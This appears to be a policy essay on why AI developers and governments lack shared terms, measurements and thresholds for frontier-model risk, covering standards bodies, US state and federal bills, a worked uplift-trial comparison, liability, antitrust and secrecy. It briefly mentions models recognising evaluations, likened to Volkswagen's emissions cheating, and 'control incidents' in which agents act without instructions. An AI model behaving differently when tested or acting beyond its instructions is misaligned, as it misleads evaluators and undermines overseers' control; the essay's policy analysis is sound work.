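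Organisations with different thresholds and responses have used the same measurement of software flaws for years. Under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a flaw that lets an attacker on the internet easily take control of a program without an account scores 9.8 (critical) if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and 8.8 (high) if the victim has to click a link. In 2019 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, gave federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high ones, so they had 15 more days if the flaw required a click. Under the payment card industry's rules, a company generally fails an external scan if it has a flaw that scores 4 or more, which includes both versions of this flaw.

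CVSS also has well-known faults. Analysts apply it inconsistently. When Julia Wunder and colleagues at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg asked 59 users to score flaws they had already scored in an earlier survey, 68% gave different severity ratings. Critics have objected that the formula turns ordered categories into precise-looking numbers without a good justification for the weights.

The most serious problem is that many organisations have used the basic CVSS score as a measure of risk, although it measures how severe a flaw is, not how likely anyone is to exploit it. In 2021 CISA began keeping a list of flaws that attackers were known to be using, with separate deadlines for federal offices. People would probably misuse a common score for AI models in a similar way. Even if its designers meant it only for comparing models, purchasers and legislators would soon choose a cutoff and attach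 consequences to it. Designers should therefore publish the margin of error with every score and state which decisions it can't support.

AI is also harder to score than software because a hosted model may change between tests. Two analysts who disagree about a software flaw can examine the same version of the code.

### What each route could make common

The table shows what each current route could realistically achieve. "Voluntary" means that developers could agree on something and still ignore it.

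| Route | Words | Measurements | Thresholds | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's best-practice programme | Voluntary | Voluntary | Unlikely | Voluntary |
| International and European standards | Yes | Slowly | Unlikely soon | Mostly management procedures |
| Frontier Model Forum | Voluntary | Partly | No | No |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Common questions | No | No | No |
| SB 53's provision on federal equivalents | No | No | For reporting only | For reporting only |
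| Federal legislation | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model, and that several existing practices have fallen behind. Under a programme announced on 12 October, the institute wants to work with developers on new practices and controls that could later inform formal standards. It does not intend to mandate anything. Developers might then agree on responses before they agree on thresholds. For instance, they might all adopt the same way of containing an agent without settling how capable an agent must be to need it. That would be useful because good containment takes less effort than a long dispute over where danger begins. The programme also complements the measurement work of the Network, whose first best-practice guide covers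 only part of testing.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a standard on basic AI terms in 2022, before most of the legal definitions of frontier models existed. Their joint AI committee has done less on measurement. Lane quotes NIST's finding that "relatively few" of the committee's projects focused on measurement and that none covered the effects of AI systems on society after deployment. In Europe, the Commission originally asked the standards bodies to cover high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices, not general-purpose models. A European standard for frontier models could have more force than any other voluntary text, because developers that follow it could be presumed to comply with the law. However, the other standards took years to write, which is too slow to keep up with models that change within months.

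**Industry groups.** The Frontier Model Forum has published preliminary taxonomies of safety evaluations, including one for biology. These help its members, who know best which tests they run, describe the same test in the same words. OpenAI has also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that an outside assessor can check. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the aim as a technical language that lets institutions "trust each other's work". If Appia succeeds, an American assessor could build on a British assessor's report instead of starting again.

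Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, warns that providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for their own systems. This warning applies most to thresholds, because a company could gain much from a passing mark that its next model would meet, but has little to gain from a misleading name for a virology test. Officials could sensibly accept the industry's vocabulary, check its measurements and set the thresholds themselves.

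The G7 countries started the Hiroshima framework, and the OECD runs it. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers to make companies easier to compare. But the answers can still be hard to compare. In a submission in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a developer answers "yes" to whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks. Another question is whether the company uses quantitative or qualitative measures of risk, and with what caveats. Two companies could both answer "yes" to that even if one runs large human trials and the other holds a meeting. The OECD could make the answers much more useful by requiring each company to name the measure, its baseline and the latest result.

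Under SB 53, California can accept a federal document in place of its own incident-reporting rules if the standards are close enough, which would give developers a single trigger for reporting. The October 2026 federal practices on control incidents are an obvious candidate, but they are a poor match because each definition covers incidents the other leaves out. The federal practices cover the Hugging Face break-in, which California excluded. California requires a report if a thief steals a model's weights and hurts someone with them, but that would not be a control incident under the federal practices, because a control incident involves agents acting without instructions.

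The frameworks that large developers must publish can also draw on shared standards. According to CalMatters, a developer has to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice. Because developers only have to describe their approach, this requirement would reveal differences more than remove them.

### The federal bills

Congress could settle all four matters for American developers, but the proposals differ in which ones they address. A draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If Congress overrode the definition of catastrophic risk that California and New York share without replacing it, American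 officials would share fewer definitions than they do today.

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would also override state laws but would give the government power to block unsafe models. The draft would impose a duty of care on developers too. Officials would need a threshold to use the blocking power consistently. A duty of care works without one, because a court can decide after an accident whether a company was careless. That makes the duty flexible, but a developer might not learn what it requires until someone has sued.

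Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, published principles in October that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A federal tester would be a good start on common measurements, since the same laboratory would test every American developer's models.

OpenAI also wants Congress to impose mandatory rules, with common requirements for testing and incident reports. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, calls for common measurements and reporting protocols internationally too. The larger dispute is over who writes the rules. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), more than a dozen campaign groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, told Senate leaders that the government,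 not AI companies, must set the standards. They also want states to remain free to go further than Congress. That would protect stronger state laws, but the country would share only a minimum standard, and states could add 50 different definitions above it.

### International declarations

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Public accounts of the Call mention no definition of a serious incident. A signatory that used the American federal practices would have sent an alert about the Hugging Face break-in, but one that used California's definition would not have had to.

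Britain's proposed Manchester Compact has no agreed text yet. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants it to cover human control of AI, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents, and plans to pursue it during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is gathering evidence on a global convention for the same year. Since the G20 includes the United States and China, even a short list of terms agreed there would reach further than anything the Network can adopt. On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for countries to negotiate a global framework within a year, leaving the definitions to those that take part.

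## Why common definitions are hard to reach

When developers report in different terms, regulators often can't tell which of two models is more dangerous, even if both developers are honest. Companies can change their definitions whenever they like, and a precise definition may expose them to lawsuits. Antitrust law limits what rivals can agree on, secrecy limits what they can publish, and governments want different things from AI policy. There is also a serious case for letting the terms differ for now, because a badly chosen common threshold could be worse than several different ones.

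### Two reports on the same danger

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether new models help beginners plan a ransomware attack on a hospital, in which criminals lock the hospital's computers and demand money. The regulator treats a model as dangerous if it raises beginners' success rate by at least 10 percentage points over internet search. Two developers send reports:

- Company A reports an uplift of 1.5 times, which its framework does not count as "meaningful". It plans no new safeguards.
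- Company B reports an uplift of 12 percentage points, which its framework does count as "meaningful". It has added safeguards.

Company B's model looks more dangerous. The regulator asks for the success rates, and both companies supply them. Each group had 100 people.

| | Internet search | Company's previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 8%, from an earlier trial | 24% | 36% |
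| Company B | 10% | Not tested | 22% |

Company A's new model scored 36 and its previous model scored 24, a ratio of 1.5 and a difference of 12 points. Company B also found a 12-point improvement, but it compared its model with internet search. Company A's model adds 28 points over internet search, so Company A, which planned no safeguards, seems to have the more dangerous model.

The regulator can also calculate a 95% interval for each model's increase over internet search. Company A's runs from about 17 to 39 points, well above the regulator's threshold of 10. Company B's runs from about 2 to 22, so its model may or may not be over the threshold. Company A's figure is less certain than its interval indicates, though, because the internet search group came from an earlier trial and may have had weaker computer skills.

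These calculations require the success rates, because a ratio of 1.5 could mean a rise from 2% to 3% or from 60% to 90%. If Company A had never tested a group using internet search, no calculation could supply that group's result. Even with every rate, the regulator can't rank the models unless the trials were similar, for example in how much time participants had. The European Commission could demand the records and, if they were inadequate, test both models itself, while the US institute could only ask the companies to cooperate.

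Companies also use different standards of proof. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026 because it could not "rule out" critical hacking ability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. By September, OpenAI believed the model met the threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling of progress that the company observes or expects can meet the threshold for automated AI research.

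That wording has already led to two documents that seem to conflict. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, that model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both can be true, since the system card covers a single model and the filing covers the company's overall progress. The filing also confirms that the November news reports were about the AI research threshold.

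OpenAI's August statement means only that the company lacked proof of safety, and Anthropic's forecast may be about models that don't exist yet. An official might still record both, along with OpenAI's September finding, under the same heading, "threshold reached".

### Changing company frameworks

Revising a threshold can make a company's later reports hard to compare with its earlier ones. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating entry-level research. Two weeks later, in February 2026, it dropped that threshold and kept only a more demanding one, based on the pace of progress.

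A regulator who recorded "not crossed" in February and "crossed" in November might think that Anthropic had passed a single threshold, when the November threshold was much higher. The public may never learn when a model passed the old threshold, because Anthropic no longer has to report it. Passing the old threshold would also have required the company to explain the main risks from models with the wrong goals and how it had reduced them. GovAI notes that Anthropic no longer commits to explaining this, though its Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis. The rewrite also removed references to radiological and nuclear weapons and to cyber operations, and GovAI found no explanation for this in the new policy.

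People who read Anthropic's old policy closely still disagree about what it promised. GovAI describes a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, so in principle every commitment was conditional. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic clearly presented the policy as unconditional. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi appreciates the company's honesty about the change but objects that the company now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

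Companies can make a good general case for revising their safety frameworks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in August that its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Thresholds can also discourage honesty. According to GovAI, one of Anthropic's reasons for its rewrite was that crossing an old threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. GovAI concludes that admitting this is better than keeping promises that a company won't follow.

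But that defence covers changing the promises, not making the results incomparable. A company can change what it will do at a threshold and still report whether a model has reached it. Regulators could ask for results under both the old and new definitions for a year, much as statistics offices sometimes run old and new surveys side by side. California requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, but it doesn't require them to report results under the old definition.

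### Legal liability

A company that publishes a precise threshold gives future plaintiffs a standard to judge it by. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that raises scores in an uplift trial by at least 10 points, and its trial finds an increase of 9, with an interval from 2 to 16. The company releases the model without the extra safeguards, and a criminal uses it to attack a hospital. The hospital's lawyers would point out that the true increase could easily have been over 10. If the company had promised only to act on "meaningful" uplift, it could more easily argue that it had kept its promise.

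California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow the framework the developer published. The state also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company sells shares, investors can also sue over misleading statements in its prospectus.

There is only circumstantial evidence that companies leave numbers out of their frameworks because they fear lawsuits. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning "rather than adopting any specific statutory definition", which is what a cautious lawyer would recommend. But the company also has a substantive reason, since it wants the policy to focus on the worst outcomes. No developer appears to have publicly attributed its vague wording to liability.

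Vague wording may also protect companies less than they hope. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because of poor security, an argument that doesn't depend on a numerical threshold. In an American negligence case, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and a careful company could cite a clear threshold and a good record of tests in its defence.

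A company that followed an industry threshold could still lose in court. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer that knew a common test missed a danger could lose for a similar reason.

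Only legislators can offer firmer protection, as the EU partly does by letting developers use the Code of Practice to show compliance. Legislators would need to limit the protection to developers that disclose all their relevant results. Otherwise a developer could pass the official test, hide a worse result from its own laboratory and still be protected.

### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. He wanted the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

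Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of all paying subscribers. They argue that an agreed slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object if a company slows down on its own, or if the companies ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

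*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the antitrust complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including a reply from OpenAI's Sam Altman that safety work need not wait for an exemption. This evidence is weak, because American courts usually want proof that rivals committed to act together, and similar public statements are rarely enough. But even a weak case is expensive to defend. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warned that the risk of antitrust scrutiny could deter joint testing and information sharing, even when they are clearly beneficial.

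Courts have good reason to be suspicious when competitors cite safety to justify restricting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. In another case, makers of steel tubing for electrical wires packed a fire safety association's meeting with their own recruits, who helped defeat, by 394 votes to 390, a proposal to approve plastic tubing. The Court held in 1988 that the company that organized this was not immune from antitrust law.

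Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI safety agreements but saw value in agency guidance. One suggested that a standards body could do the work under existing law. Another, citing the engineers' case, worried that the agencies would start weighing lost competition against safety, which may be unlawful and is outside their expertise.

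An antitrust exemption would face strong political opposition anyway. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. None appears to have become law. By September, Senator Josh Hawley could see "no world" in which he would support one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration has called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article describes an exemption for a coordinated slowdown, much broader than the waiver Amodei had publicly requested.

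Guidance is more realistic. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they sought comments on new ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, asked them to include safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity work, meaning descriptions of conduct that the agencies promise not to challenge. Until the agencies issue safe harbours, a company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

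Antitrust law is probably only a minor obstacle to common definitions and measurements, because companies that agree to measure uplift in the same way can each still release whatever they like. It is a major obstacle to a private agreement about when to stop. If five companies agree that none will release a model that adds more than 10 points of uplift, they restrict what customers can buy. Even a common measurement could raise antitrust problems if it were too expensive for small developers. A government body can reduce this risk by consulting the companies separately and writing the definition itself.

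### Trade secrets and hazardous details

The details that make results comparable can also help attackers and competitors. A list of tasks from the hospital trial might show which steps most beginners fail. A full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities could give competitors useful methods. Anthropic therefore redacts sensitive details from its Risk Reports, including some about its training methods and partner organisations. GovAI objects that Anthropic decides what to redact, and that its policy requires independent review only under narrow conditions. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request an outside review.

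But the regulator in the example needs much less than a full account. The success rates, group sizes, alternative, time limit, participants' backgrounds, state of the safeguards and model version would be enough to start. A criminal couldn't learn how to attack a hospital from any of these. Criminals might still use published success rates to choose a model, so a company could reasonably give the rates only to officials.

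California has a partial solution for published documents. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

Confidential reports can give a regulator the information it needs, but the law may prevent it from sharing that information with other regulators. American federal employees can face criminal charges for disclosing a company's trade secrets without authorisation. The European Commission can share confidential information with foreign regulators only if they have agreed to protect it. An official in Washington might therefore know that Company A's model adds 28 points, and one in Brussels that Company B's adds 12, but neither could compare the two results. The US government's threshold for covered frontier models is also hard to compare with other regulators' thresholds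 because it is classified.

### Governments with different aims

Some disagreements would remain even if every government had the same data. NIST's published mission for the US institute includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation and ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". Most of the developers covered by the EU's rules on systemic risk are American, so an American official who helped Europe write a precise threshold would make those rules easier to enforce against American companies.

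The governments also worry about different risks. An American official focused on demonstrable risks such as hacking might see no need for a common measure of manipulation, while a European official would need one to enforce the Code of Practice.

Governments can cooperate when the result doesn't commit them to anything. The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 together because both wanted to know how well a Chinese model could hack, and neither had to act on the result. This cooperation produced shared measurements, but it is poor evidence that the same governments could agree on a threshold with consequences for their own companies.

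Developers are pushing for more agreement. Anthropic's policy urges countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, "to avoid a race to the bottom". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonised frameworks for transparency and accountability. Companies would save money by writing one report for several governments, but they would save just as much if the common rules were weak, so their support for common rules doesn't show that the result would be safe.

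### The case for letting terms differ

GovAI argues that the industry shouldn't settle prematurely on one approach, and recent experience supports this. If governments had adopted Anthropic's entry-level researcher threshold in 2025, every developer would now have to use a test that Anthropic itself found hard to apply objectively. Compute thresholds have already become less useful, because some of the most capable models now fall below California's. A legislature may need years to replace a bad measure that a company could replace in weeks.

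Different approaches also let developers learn from one another. When GovAI reviewed Anthropic's policy in early 2026, it found that no other frontier developer gave structured explanations of its decisions to proceed, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. A common template written a year earlier might have left these explanations out. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same, but this promise would have little effect if every company used the same safeguards.

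Companies could also settle on the weakest threshold. Suppose five companies would add safeguards when a model's uplift reaches 5, 8, 10, 15 and 30 points respectively, and each refuses any stricter threshold. Of these, the only one they can all accept is 30. The company that used to act at 5 points could then wait until 30 and still claim to follow the industry standard. GovAI similarly worries that other companies might use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

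This outcome isn't inevitable. When New York legislators aligned the RAISE Act with California's law, they dropped some provisions but made the casualty threshold stricter. Legislatures can do this because they don't need every company to agree, as voluntary bodies usually do.

A single test is also easier to cheat. American regulators revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. AI developers might not need to cheat deliberately, because models already recognise many tests without being programmed to. Officials can keep the test tasks private and replace them often, but outsiders then have to trust the score.

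However, variety protects the public only if developers or officials run several tests on the same model. Suppose that two different tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The chance that both tests miss the same dangerous model is only 4%, but if each company uses only its own test, the chance of a miss is still 20%.

On balance, the case for variety is a strong argument against a common threshold but a weak one against common reporting. A developer can choose its own threshold and still disclose its success rates and what it compared the model with. This disclosure would make it easier to learn which company's approach works best, which is the main benefit supporters of variety want.

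### What could remove each obstacle

| Obstacle | A voluntary body | Legislation | Better measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts in reports | Can write a standard list for willing companies | Can require companies to supply the facts | Not needed |
| Changing frameworks | Can ask for results under old and new definitions | Can require both | Would make some revisions unnecessary |
| Liability | Can't remove it | Can protect companies that disclose fully | Would give courts better evidence |
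| Antitrust | Can develop words and tests, preferably with agency guidance | Can set limits itself, so that rivals need not agree on them | Wouldn't help |
| Secrecy | Can identify facts that are safe to share | Can require disclosure to officials and let them share it abroad | Could reduce the detail needed |
| Different government aims | Can work around them on words and measurements | Would need agreement between governments | Wouldn't help |
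| Young science | Can compare methods | Can't remove it | Essential |

As a first step toward better measurement, a laboratory could run both tests from the example on both companies' models, with an internet search group for each test. That would take six groups, or 600 people at 100 per group. If Company A's model came out ahead on both tests, the regulator could rank the models without choosing between the companies' definitions. If each model came out ahead on a different test, the tests would probably be measuring different skills, and officials would have good reason not to adopt either as the common test yet.
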